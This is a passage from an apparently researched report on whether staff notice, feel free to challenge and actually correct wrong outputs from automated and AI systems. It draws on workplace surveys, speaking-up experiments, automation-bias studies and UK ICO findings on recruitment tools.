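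The questions also seem to have been about different things. An employee can raise a concern about AI by telling a manager that it might cost them their job, and executives may have had this kind of conversation in mind. Reporting that the company's hiring software marks down older applicants is riskier, because it implicitly criticizes whoever chose the software.

A fairer test would ask executives what percentage of their own staff feel safe reporting a harmful output, then ask those staff whether they do. Executives would probably guess too high, because frightened employees hide their fear from them. Writer's 2025 survey of 800 American executives and 800 employees found a gap that is easier to interpret, because both groups judged the same thing. In that survey, 75% of executives thought their company's adoption of AI had gone well, compared with 45% of employees. But the question was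 about success rather than fear, and the survey came from the same sponsor and research firm.

The US hospital survey described below could provide a better comparison because its results are broken down by respondents' characteristics. Readers can compare how managers and staff answered the same questions about the same hospitals.

### Writer's interest in the results

Writer gains from publicity about companies that manage AI badly. After summarizing the findings, it turns to its own platform, which it says delivers an average return on investment of 333%. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a Writer vice-president praises the research firm for "driving lead velocity" (roughly, bringing in potential customers quickly) and says their previous survey received more than 100 media mentions within four weeks.

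This means Writer had a reason to ask questions likely to produce striking answers and to describe them in striking terms, though it doesn't make the numbers false. The press release says 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, and its examples of sabotage include refusing to use AI. The 29% might therefore include employees who gave up on a tool because its answers kept being wrong.

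The same press release reports that 77% of executives would not consider promoting people who refuse to become proficient in AI. According to HRreview, Writer's report warned that pressure to embrace AI could discourage employees from speaking up, especially if they feared looking resistant to innovation. An employee who has heard such threats has good reason to wonder whether reporting a faulty output will look like refusing to adopt AI.

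### How often staff have something to question

Writer's published figures don't show how many employees saw a harmful output and kept quiet about it, which a filter question would have settled. About 336 of the 1,200 employees had seen one and about 360 feared retaliation, so anywhere from zero to 336 could belong to both groups.

Surveys about a particular system can be more informative. One of the most important is about Horizon, the accounting system used in British post offices. For years the Post Office held sub-postmasters, who run branches, personally responsible for shortfalls in Horizon's figures, and prosecuted hundreds of them. Faults in the software had caused many of the shortfalls.

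The chair of the public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey current sub-postmasters, and the inquiry published the results as evidence in YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024). According to the BBC's *Post Office IT system still causing cash shortfalls*, YouGov invited 6,532 people between 18 July and 15 August, and 1,015 responded. Of these, 92% reported some kind of problem with Horizon in the previous 12 months.

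More than half of the respondents had experienced "unexplained discrepancies", which one sub-postmaster described as regular and often changing from day to day. This finding is more relevant to questioning outputs than the 92%, which is the wrong figure to quote because the most common problems were frozen screens and lost connections, and nobody could mistake those for a correct result.

Only 15.5% of those invited responded, and people with a problem had more reason to take part. But even if none of the 5,517 who did not respond had seen an unexplained discrepancy, 508 people had. That is about 8% of everyone invited, enough to show that the problem was not confined to a handful of branches.

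A discrepancy can come from a miscounted till as well as a software fault, and the sub-postmaster may have no way to tell which. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such a person lacks epistemic access, however brave they are.

The inquiry commissioned the survey, so sub-postmasters were not answering questions from the organisation that could pursue them for money. But YouGov invited only current sub-postmasters to this survey, so the results exclude anyone whom Horizon had already driven out of the job. A second survey dealt with compensation.

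### Nurses who disagree with the software

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed its members from 18 January to 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Nurses reported how the software's results compared with their own judgment and whether they could change those results. Most of the percentages cover only nurses whose workplace had the software they were asked about.

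| What nurses reported | Who the percentage covers | Share of all respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 69% said their assessment did not match the computer's measure of how ill a patient was | The half whose employers use such a measure | About 35% |
| 48% said automated handover reports did not match their assessment | The roughly 12% whose handovers AI helps to write | About 6% |
| 29% could not change the software's assessments, such as pain scores | Nurses in facilities with devices that capture images and sound | Not published |
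| 40% could not modify a predictive score, such as a patient's risk of complications | Nurses in facilities that use such scores | Not published |

National Nurses United later repeated the 29% in its magazine but left out the condition about devices, so the figure seemed to describe nurses and AI in general.

The first two results show that many nurses have doubts, but not how often. A nurse who disagrees with the computer once a year counts the same as one who disagrees every shift. The results also don't show whether the nurse or the computer was right. Cathy Kennedy, the union's vice-president, said the software regularly underrates how ill patients are, which leaves wards with too few nurses. If she is right, a nurse who keeps a doubt quiet may also be accepting a heavier workload for colleagues.

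National Nurses United was campaigning for an immediate pause on new AI in health care, so members who agreed with the campaign were probably more likely to respond. The press release doesn't give the number invited. In the survey, 60% of respondents disagreed with the statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would have lowered that figure.

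The findings about changing scores are probably the most useful, because someone could check whether the software lets a nurse correct a pain score. Some nurses may have that option without knowing it. Those who don't have it are in the same position as Colin, the hotline worker with no override button.

### Questioning people with more authority

The largest body of data is about challenging people rather than software. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a staff questionnaire called the Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) and collects results from hospitals that use it. The latest report listed in AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, from 2024, covers 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 people.

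The number of respondents doesn't make the results representative, because hospitals decide whether to run the survey and whether to submit the answers. A hospital where staff are very afraid of management might well do neither. AHRQ warns that the database does not represent all US hospitals.

The older version of the questionnaire included a statement very close to this report's subject, "Staff feel free to question the decisions or actions of those with more authority". The current version, SOPS 2.0, instead has an item on whether staff speak up when they see someone with more authority doing something unsafe for patients. The new item is about what staff do rather than how they feel, and it covers only unsafe acts rather than any decision, so it should be easier to answer favourably.

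Small differences in wording can change the results a great deal. Among one group of hospital staff who completed the older version, 70% of answers were favourable on whether staff speak up freely about possible harm to patients, but only 21% were favourable on whether they feel free to question those with more authority. In a group of primary care staff, the figures were 77% and 60%. If an employer adapts these statements to software, the results may depend on whether staff see an output as a possible danger to patients or as an instruction from a superior.

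This also makes it risky to draw a long-run trend. Reports on the older version, such as Famolaro (2016), in *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, measured something different from reports on SOPS 2.0, such as AHRQ (2021). In 2018, only 47% of answers about punishment for mistakes were favourable, the lowest result for any topic. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, from an association of nurse leaders, gives 64% for fair treatment after mistakes in 2024. The higher figure may not reflect an improvement, because both the questions and the hospitals surveyed had changed.

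In the 2024 results, about 80% of respondents rated supervisors favourably on considering staff suggestions and dealing with safety concerns, while 64% rated leaders favourably on how they treat people who make mistakes. For staff who check software, the lower figure may be the better guide, because overriding an output that turns out to be right is also a mistake. Only 55% thought there were enough staff for the workload, so some people willing to check an output may not have the time.

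One SOPS 2.0 statement is "staff are afraid to ask questions when something does not seem right". Respondents choose from "never" to "always", so a higher score means more fear. AHRQ instructs hospitals to submit the original answers to such statements without reversing the scale. If a hospital reversed the scale by mistake, a unit where staff are often afraid to ask questions could appear to be one where they rarely are.

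A respondent could apply that statement to a strange result on a screen, but it doesn't mention software. AHRQ has optional extra questions about health IT, but the results it lists for them are still from a 2017 pilot with more than 9,000 respondents in 44 hospitals. Newer figures may follow, since hospitals could submit answers to the extra questions along with the main survey in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 share your SOPS Hospital Survey results* (2026), a notice from a California hospital association.

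### What people report doing

Surveys that ask health workers whether they speak up have produced very different results. In AONL's *Cultures of silence among health professionals threaten patient safety, study finds*, 32% of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators say they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005. But in Cole, Bersick and Skarbek's *The courage to speak out* (2019), most of the nurses sampled reported speaking up about safety problems.

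Part of the difference may come from who took part, since Cole and colleagues used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach). How people count their own behaviour could also explain a lot. Suppose 100 nurses each see ten unsafe acts in a year and speak up about three of them. All 100 can truthfully say they have spoken up, but many will say no if asked whether they speak up when they see something unsafe, because they usually don't. People may also overreport speaking up because it is admirable, so even the 32% may be too high.

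Nearly 10% of the nurses in the study by Cole and colleagues had not spoken up because they feared retaliation. This is about a third of Writer's figure, but the two figures measure different things. The nurses had kept quiet about something, while the employees Writer surveyed did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour, whether or not they had seen any. Employees who have never seen a bad output can still fear the consequences of reporting one, so asking whether people feel safe will usually find more fear than asking whether they have kept quiet.

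### Daily users and everyone else

Writer surveyed only employees who use AI, 70% of whom used it for at least half an hour a day. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* describes a 2026 survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers in 29 sectors, which was not limited to AI users. One of its main results is also 28%, but this is the share who worry about being able to spot errors and bias, whereas Writer's 28% is the share who had already seen something go badly wrong.

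The 28% in Henley's survey lack confidence in their own judgment, so a promise of no retaliation would not help them much. Most workers also have little official guidance. About 60% said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they didn't know whether it had any, down from 68% a year earlier. These workers may not know whether they are allowed to reject an output or whom to tell about a fault.

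Henley also found that 63% of workers sometimes choose not to use available AI tools. This may be good judgment about which tasks suit the tool, but it overlaps with what Writer calls sabotage. Workers can also avoid a doubtful output this way without questioning it in front of anyone, and a survey about challenging outputs would miss this.

These two surveys can't show whether daily users are more or less willing than others to challenge AI, because Henley's main findings concern attitudes and confidence rather than fear of reporting. Daily users see more outputs, so they have more chances to find a bad one. They may also have chosen the tool because they trust it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask daily users and other workers the same questions and record how many outputs each person handles.

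### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that workers often have reason to question automated outputs. Sub-postmasters reported this to an inquiry, nurses to a union and office workers to a software company, three organisations with quite different interests. None of these surveys gives a reliable rate, though. The first two probably attracted people with complaints, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from random samples.

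In two surveys, a minority of workers also reported fear of retaliation, 10% in one and 30% in the other. The questions and the kinds of worker differed, so the true figure for staff who check automated outputs may fall outside that range.

The other two findings most relevant to an employer each come from a single sponsor's survey. Only the nurses' union measured how many people lack the power to change a score, and only Writer asked executives whether staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. An employer can check the first finding in an afternoon by sitting with a nurse and trying to change a score.

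## Whether people who say they would speak up do so

An employer who reads that most staff would challenge a wrong output usually wants to know whether they actually will. Suppose 34 of 40 hotline workers say they would tell a supervisor about a doubtful score, but only 17 do so when they see one. If all 17 are among the 34, the survey overstates how many people speak up but still identifies the group more likely to do so. If the 17 are spread evenly through the staff, with 14 or 15 among the 34 and two or three among the other six, the answers don't help predict who will speak up.

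An employer can use survey answers to compare shifts even if staff exaggerate their willingness to speak up, as long as the exaggeration is about the same on every shift. To estimate how many bad scores will get through, the employer needs an accurate count of the staff who would speak up. Researchers have tested whether stated willingness matches how often people speak up and whether people who say they are more willing do so more often, though mostly with clinicians and students and rarely with software.

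### Clinicians' intentions

The strongest evidence is a systematic review by Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, which covers ten studies with 1,623 doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Each study measured what clinicians intended to do and then what they did. The behaviours included washing hands, educating patients and choosing drugs, but not speaking up.

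The results depended heavily on how the behaviour was measured. When clinicians reported their own behaviour, models based on their intentions explained 15% to 40% of the variance in it. When the data came from observers or records, the median correlation between intention and behaviour was only 0.14, and individual results ranged from −0.42 to 0.52.

A correlation of 0.14 between saying one would speak up and doing so is of little use to an employer. If half of a hotline's workers said they would challenge doubtful scores, and half of all the workers did, that correlation would mean that 57% of those who said they would challenge scores did so, compared with 43% of those who said they wouldn't.

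One of the ten studies, by O'Boyle and colleagues (2001), measured hand washing among 120 hospital nurses by self-report and by observation. The nurses' intentions correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they washed their hands, but at only 0.09 with what observers saw. The observers watched each nurse for only two hours, or until ten occasions for hand washing had come up, so part of the difference could be chance.

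The review has other weaknesses. Its studies had usable data from only 43% of the clinicians they approached, and the three smallest had 50 participants or fewer. One study judged whether nurses had taught their patients by what the nurses wrote in the charts, so nurses who taught patients without recording it appeared not to have done what they intended.

Eccles and colleagues nevertheless concluded that intention appears to be a valid stand-in for behaviour when researchers are developing ways to change clinical practice. That seems too optimistic if the aim is to predict what people will do, because the consistent results came from the studies in which clinicians reported their own behaviour.

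Later research with routine records was less encouraging. In *Explaining clinical behaviors using multiple theoretical models*, Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) surveyed dentists and family doctors in Scotland and northern England about five kinds of treatment decision. They used the answers, which covered things such as attitudes, habits and confidence, to test how well several psychological theories explained three outcomes. The figures below are for the four theories that performed best.

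| Outcome | Variation explained (median for each theory) |
| --- | --- |
| What clinicians said they intended to do | 25–42.6% |
| What they said they would do in written cases | 6.2–16% |
| What the records showed they did | 2.4–6.3% |

Questionnaire answers therefore predicted other questionnaire answers best. The theories explained responses to the written cases, which resemble the vignettes in a speaking-up survey, better than they explained conduct. But some of the records of conduct were crude. To judge whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics for coughs and colds, the researchers had to use the number of antibiotic prescriptions issued by the doctor's whole practice, which might not match even an honest doctor's answers.

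### Describing past conduct

People asked what they did last time don't have to predict their behaviour, but they can still misremember or flatter themselves. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, reviewed 15 reports from 11 studies that checked indirect measures, including clinicians' own accounts, against direct observation. The observers used recordings, sat in on consultations or posed as patients.

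The reviewers called the evidence on clinicians' accounts inconclusive. For the nurses' hand washing, the correlation between self-report and observation was 0.21. For doctors' advice on giving up smoking it was much higher, though the review gives it as 0.77 in one place and 0.54 in another. The difference may have to do with the questions. The doctors described a consultation that had just ended, whereas the nurses gave a general estimate two weeks to four months before anyone observed them. That is a reason to ask hotline workers about their most recent doubt.

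Only four of the 15 reports used appropriate statistics. A correlation can be high even when people consistently exaggerate. If every worker claimed twice as many challenges as they had made, the correlation between claimed and actual challenges would be 1.

Averages can also match when the answers behind them are wrong. In a Dutch study in the review, 25 family doctors wrote down how they would treat a urinary infection, and had also treated actors posing as patients with the same complaint. They listed an average of 9.9 actions on paper, compared with 10.0 in the consultations. But they left out some essential things that they did in practice and added less important ones that they didn't do. An employer could find that reported and actual challenges match in total, even though some staff claim too many and others too few.

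### Predicting defiance

People can be badly wrong about how they would respond to someone in authority. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) had an experimenter ask 149 people to write a message encouraging others to take part in an ethically dubious study of sensory deprivation. They could write it, refuse, or report the experimenter by ticking a box on an ethics committee's form and putting it in a mailbox. Of the 149, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the study. When the researchers asked another 138 people what they would have done, only 4% thought they would have complied.

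One group made the predictions and another was tested, so the experiment can't show whether someone who expects to refuse is more likely to do so than someone who doesn't. Overall, though, the predictions were far too optimistic. If the two groups were alike, 96 of every 100 people would expect not to obey, but 77 would obey, so at least 73 would do the opposite of what they had predicted.

Cowardice may not explain all of this, because some of those who complied may not have noticed a problem. The researchers deliberately made the experimenter's introduction ambiguous to see whether anyone would question it. People who are asked "What would you do?" already know that there is something to object to, as do staff who are asked whether they would challenge a wrong score.

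Compliance also varies with the situation. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to a man, secretly an actor, as he failed at a task. Only 30% obeyed throughout. The 77% obedience rate from the later experiment is therefore not a general rate that an employer could apply to its own staff.

### The weak plank

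Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, designed an experiment to observe whether people would raise a safety concern. Participants, who thought the study was about creativity, spent five minutes thinking of uses for a wooden plank. The instructions said the plank could carry only a small weight, though it could actually hold at least 125 kg. A research assistant then prepared to test someone else's ideas, which included sitting on the plank or, in a later version, walking across it between two chairs. The assistant went ahead unless the participant objected.

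Afterwards, the participants said whether they had been concerned and whether they had raised a concern. The researchers compared the second answer with their own observations.

| | Sitting on the plank | Walking across it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the comparison | 68 | 75 |
| Said they had been concerned | 28 | 51 |
| Concerned but said nothing | 16 (57%) | 25 (49%) |
| Misreported whether they had spoken up | 23% | 19% |

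About half of the people who thought someone might get hurt kept quiet, even though the assistant was a stranger with no power over them. In the walking version, those who kept quiet worried more than those who spoke up about offending the assistant or looking like a troublemaker.

The experiment tested people's accounts of what they had done, not their predictions of what they would do. About a fifth gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about something that had happened in the same session. In the sitting version, people were much more likely to claim falsely that they had spoken up than that they hadn't. This difference was weaker in the walking version and could have been due to chance.

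Even so, people's reports of what they had done correlated with what they did at 0.47 in the sitting version and 0.64 in the walking version, a much closer match than between clinicians' intentions and their recorded conduct. Some apparent errors may also have been disagreements about what counts as raising a concern. Some participants raised the danger by remarking politely that the plank should be safe for a child, and they might not have remembered that as an objection.

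Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) ran a larger experiment with 404 people and treated speaking up as a matter of degree. In *The sounds of safety silence*, they call voice "muted" when people hold back part of a concern, for example by hinting at a danger without naming it. A hotline worker who says, "That's a high one, isn't it?" may later report having questioned the score, while the supervisor remembers only small talk. A survey could reduce this problem by asking whether the worker told anyone that the score might be wrong.

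### Mistakes made on purpose

Hospital simulations come closer to a junior employee having to contradict someone senior. Schwappach and Gehring describe one by St. Pierre and colleagues in which a senior anaesthetist deliberately created dangerous situations, for example by giving drugs that would have killed a real patient. The nurses and junior doctors challenged the anaesthetist in only a few of these situations.

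Hospital staff seem much more willing to speak up when answering a survey than in the simulation. In a survey of labour and delivery staff that Schwappach and Gehring also summarise, only 12% of respondents were reluctant to speak up about an invented case that they thought could seriously harm the patient. But the survey and the simulation involved different people from different specialties, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone said they would speak up and then didn't. To test that, researchers would have to survey a team and then put the same team through the simulation.

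In an experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), a surgeon's manner affected whether medical students spoke up. The students' general willingness to speak up was measured a week earlier, so that measure could not account for which surgeon they would get. A hotline worker might likewise challenge a score in front of one supervisor but not another, so a question about "your supervisor" should predict conduct better than a question about speaking up in general.

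Noort and colleagues point out that the surgical experiment didn't ask whether the students were concerned. Some who stayed silent may have missed the danger, and counting them as afraid would exaggerate the gap between what people say they would do and what they do.

Simulations might also exaggerate silence because nobody is in real danger. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 real accidents and found that crew members spoke up in all but two. Earlier research, based mostly on imagined and simulated hazards, had suggested that people raise only about 44% of their concerns.

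The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts accidents and the other counts concerns. A crew that raised one concern may have kept others to itself, and the transcripts would not show it. The study also left out normal flights and near misses, including any on which a warning prevented an accident. Pilots also have a strong reason to speak because they share the danger, whereas a wrong hotline score harms a family that the worker may never meet.

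### Trust in software

Researchers studying automation have more often asked people whether they trust a system than whether they would challenge it. On the popular 12-item trust scale mentioned earlier, by Jian and colleagues (2000), respondents report their impressions of a system, such as whether it is dependable and whether they are wary of it, but not what they do with its outputs. Some scales also cover willingness to rely on the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes one with only two questions, "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?"

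*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, reports that a three-item version of the Jian scale predicted how far people intended to rely on a system. The research on clinicians gives reason to doubt that a scale that predicts intentions will predict behavior equally well.

Experiments have found a moderate link between trust and behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI. Their stated trust in it correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who trusted the AI less also used the underlying evidence more, though trust explained only about 8% of the variation in that. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These results are some of the best support for the idea that attitudes to software affect whether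 people check it.

How often people follow advice does not show whether they follow it when it is right. Suppose two hotline workers each accept 80 of 100 scores from a tool, and 20 of the 100 are wrong. One worker rejects exactly the 20 wrong scores, while the other rejects 20 correct ones and so catches no errors. They rely on the tool equally and might give identical answers about trusting it.

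Researchers call the first worker's behaviour appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it and concluded that trust scores don't show whether people have it. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so trust scores might be more closely related to appropriate reliance among professionals who know the subject and use the same system every day.

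Distrust doesn't always lead people to rely on a system less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI and complained that it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. This evidence comes partly from the students' own descriptions of their habits. Still, a hotline worker who distrusts the risk score could follow it to avoid talking to the supervisor.

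People may also fail to realise that a system deserves less trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI chatbot, then answered again. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer, and others always for the wrong one until the final question. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful chatbots 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%.

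The participants who followed bad advice didn't know that the assistant kept making mistakes, so they could all have said sincerely that they would challenge one that did. The experiments probably overstate the problem for experienced staff, because the researchers chose difficult questions. In a trial run, people got 47% right, about as many as they would have by guessing between the two options. But hotline workers often never find out whether a score was right, so they too lack the feedback that affected the results.

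Complacency is even harder to measure by asking people, because they may not have noticed that they stopped checking. Joan, for example, could sincerely deny being complacent.

### Doubts that nobody voiced

This evidence gives little support for using a survey to forecast how staff will behave. Employers still have reason to ask staff questions, because they can't learn everything they need to know by watching behaviour.

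Noort and colleagues designed the plank experiment because they distrusted self-reports, and they recorded what people did on video. In the walking version, 42 people said nothing. The video could show who spoke but not which of the silent people had been worried, so the researchers still needed a questionnaire. In it, 25 said they had kept a concern to themselves and 17 said they had had none.

A workplace is much harder to observe than a laboratory. Concerns come up unpredictably and pass quickly, so an observer might spend weeks at a hotline and see only a handful. Workers may also behave differently while someone is watching.

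Override logs also miss unspoken doubts. Chatbot transcripts contain more, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise AI answers, notes that transcripts record what people say next and leave their private beliefs largely unobserved.

Even spoken objections can be missing from records. In one of the studies that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, researchers taped consultations with family doctors. The medical records included only 31% of the smoking advice on the tapes, whereas patients remembered 74%. Similarly, a supervisor who talks a worker out of an objection may not record it, but the worker will probably remember it.

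Observation is an imperfect standard for judging self-reports. In another of the studies, video captured a median of only 48% of what happened in a consultation, so when a clinician's account and a recording disagree, the clinician is sometimes right.

Fear can distort survey answers too, but answering a survey takes less courage than challenging someone at work. A worker who is too afraid to contradict a supervisor during a call may be willing to tick a box in private a week later.

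Participants in the plank experiment tended to misreport in the direction that flattered them. So if 12 of 40 hotline workers say they recently kept a doubt to themselves, the true number is more likely to be above 12 than below it, unless some of them have a grievance against the software. Claims to have spoken up are less trustworthy than these admissions, and promises to speak up next time are less trustworthy still.

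Workers are also the only people who know why they kept quiet. One might write that they let a score stand last month because the supervisor was too busy to talk. Because this describes what the worker did rather than predicting what they will do, the manager learns that staff need someone to ask when the supervisor is busy, whether or not that worker speaks up next time.

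## From comfortable staff to errors caught

A wrong output is corrected only if a worker notices the error, is willing to object and does so, and the objection changes the outcome. A survey about comfort mainly covers willingness.

Imagine that a large hotline produces 1,000 wrong scores. Workers notice 60% of them and are willing to object to 80% of the ones they notice. They go on to object in half of those cases, and 70% of their objections change the outcome. These figures are only illustrative, but multiplying them gives the share of errors that the hotline corrects:

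0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168, or 16.8%

| Step | Chance | Wrong scores still on course for correction | Lost at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker notices | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Worker is willing to object | 80% | 480 | 120 |
| Worker objects | 50% | 240 | 240 |
| Objection changes the outcome | 70% | 168 | 72 |

The hotline would correct 21% of the errors if the employer made every worker willing to object, and 25.2% if the employer instead got workers to notice 90% of wrong scores. Willingness was already at 80%, so raising it to 100% could increase corrections by only a quarter.

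This assumes that changing one probability leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true. People who become willing only after a reassuring talk from management may still hesitate more than their colleagues. If they object in a quarter of cases instead of half, the hotline corrects 18.9% of errors when all staff are willing. Better noticing could also help less than expected, because the extra errors would probably be subtle and hard to prove. If only 40% of objections to those errors succeed, the hotline corrects 21.6% of all errors.

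Workers who can override an output alone change the outcome by objecting, but at a hotline where a supervisor has to agree, a worker can object without changing the outcome.

### Noticing

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that bears on whether people notice errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

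| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could reject a suggestion just by entering a different rating, with no supervisor to persuade, so discomfort probably explains little of the drop. The drop may be larger or smaller in ordinary work, where suggestions come from a real product and are probably wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But a run of ten good suggestions is short compared with the months of good scores that a hotline worker may have seen.

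Newer experiments have found smaller effects, at least among experienced staff. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the contrast between the groups is rough.

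In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. The drop was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because people had to form their own view first. An employer could copy this by hiding the score until the worker has read the file.

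Other remedies are less promising. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Explanations can make things worse. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians, choosing antidepressants for invented patients, were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In the Cabinet Office's example, Sarah, the hiring manager, had a plausible rationale beside every score.

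Almost all of this evidence is about medicine, and even there it covers only certain tasks. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with ultrasound, so applying the figures to ultrasound is uncertain, and applying them to a child-welfare hotline is much more uncertain.

### Hiring managers and low scores

People also miss errors in outputs they never look at. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published findings on employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

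The main problem was that managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to review the answers of low-scoring ones. In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person entered them.

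This manager might notice when a weak candidate has a green label, but would hardly ever notice when a strong one has a red label. If a tool scores 50 candidates too high and 50 too low, and the manager properly reads 90% of the first group's applications and 10% of the second's, the manager cannot catch 50 of the 100 mistakes, however willing they are to question the tool. The same thing would happen at a hotline where workers opened the family's file only when the score was high.

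The findings come from more than 30 employers that spoke to the ICO voluntarily, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Key findings* calls them a snapshot and says the work covered employers' processes, not what happened to candidates. The findings therefore can't show how many good applicants were rejected.

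Organisations describe their own checking much more favourably. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered many uses of AI besides recruitment, so it doesn't contradict the recruitment findings. But an employer in the ICO's case study could have sincerely answered that it checked outputs.

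#### The ICO's draft guidance

Under UK law, if no human is meaningfully involved in a significant decision about a person, the organisation must tell that person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says a reviewer needs, among other things, to have the authority to change the decision, be trained in the system's limits, and attend to the relevant data. The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The list of criteria does not mention comfort, but Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes earlier ICO advice that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system.

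The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is late. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. ICO's *Technology*, a list of planned guidance, now gives the date as "Winter 2026", and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. Courts will have to take into account a statutory code on the subject, but lawyers do not expect it to take effect until 2027.

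### Objecting

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories by details such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Advisers could change it, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

The EDPS's explanation includes excessive workloads, too little training, and a lack of clear guidelines on when to override, as well as managers who discouraged or banned overrides. The way the program displayed its results also made it hard for advisers to judge whether a category suited the person in front of them. Some advisers may therefore have had no doubts to raise, and others may have had doubts but no time or permission to act on them.

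The managers who stood in the way themselves feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A message from headquarters that everyone was free to question the program would have done little to help an adviser whose manager prohibited it. Headquarters could have learned from a survey where managers were doing this, provided the questions covered authority and time as well as comfort.

Even with permission, staff object less often than they say they would, which is why willingness and objecting are separate steps in the chain.

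### Wanting to object

Someone can notice what an output does and feel free to challenge it, but see no reason to. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied whether people would correct biased recommendations in hiring and lending. According to the EDPS, the research included experiments with 1,400 professionals, some with recommendations from an AI system and some without. One system was designed to reduce bias, and another was not.

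The professionals showed no tendency to follow the fairer system more often, as they should have if human oversight filtered out bias. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

The professionals may not have recognised which recommendations were unfair, but their preference for the company's interests suggests that motive mattered too. This is why Sterz and colleagues include fitting intentions among their conditions for effective oversight. A recruiter who thinks the company wants people who won't take parental leave may not regard a low score for a young woman as an error. That recruiter could leave the score unchanged and still truthfully report being very comfortable questioning the system.

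An employer that wants staff to catch a particular kind of error therefore has to tell them that it counts as an error and avoid rewarding them for letting it through.

### Changing the outcome

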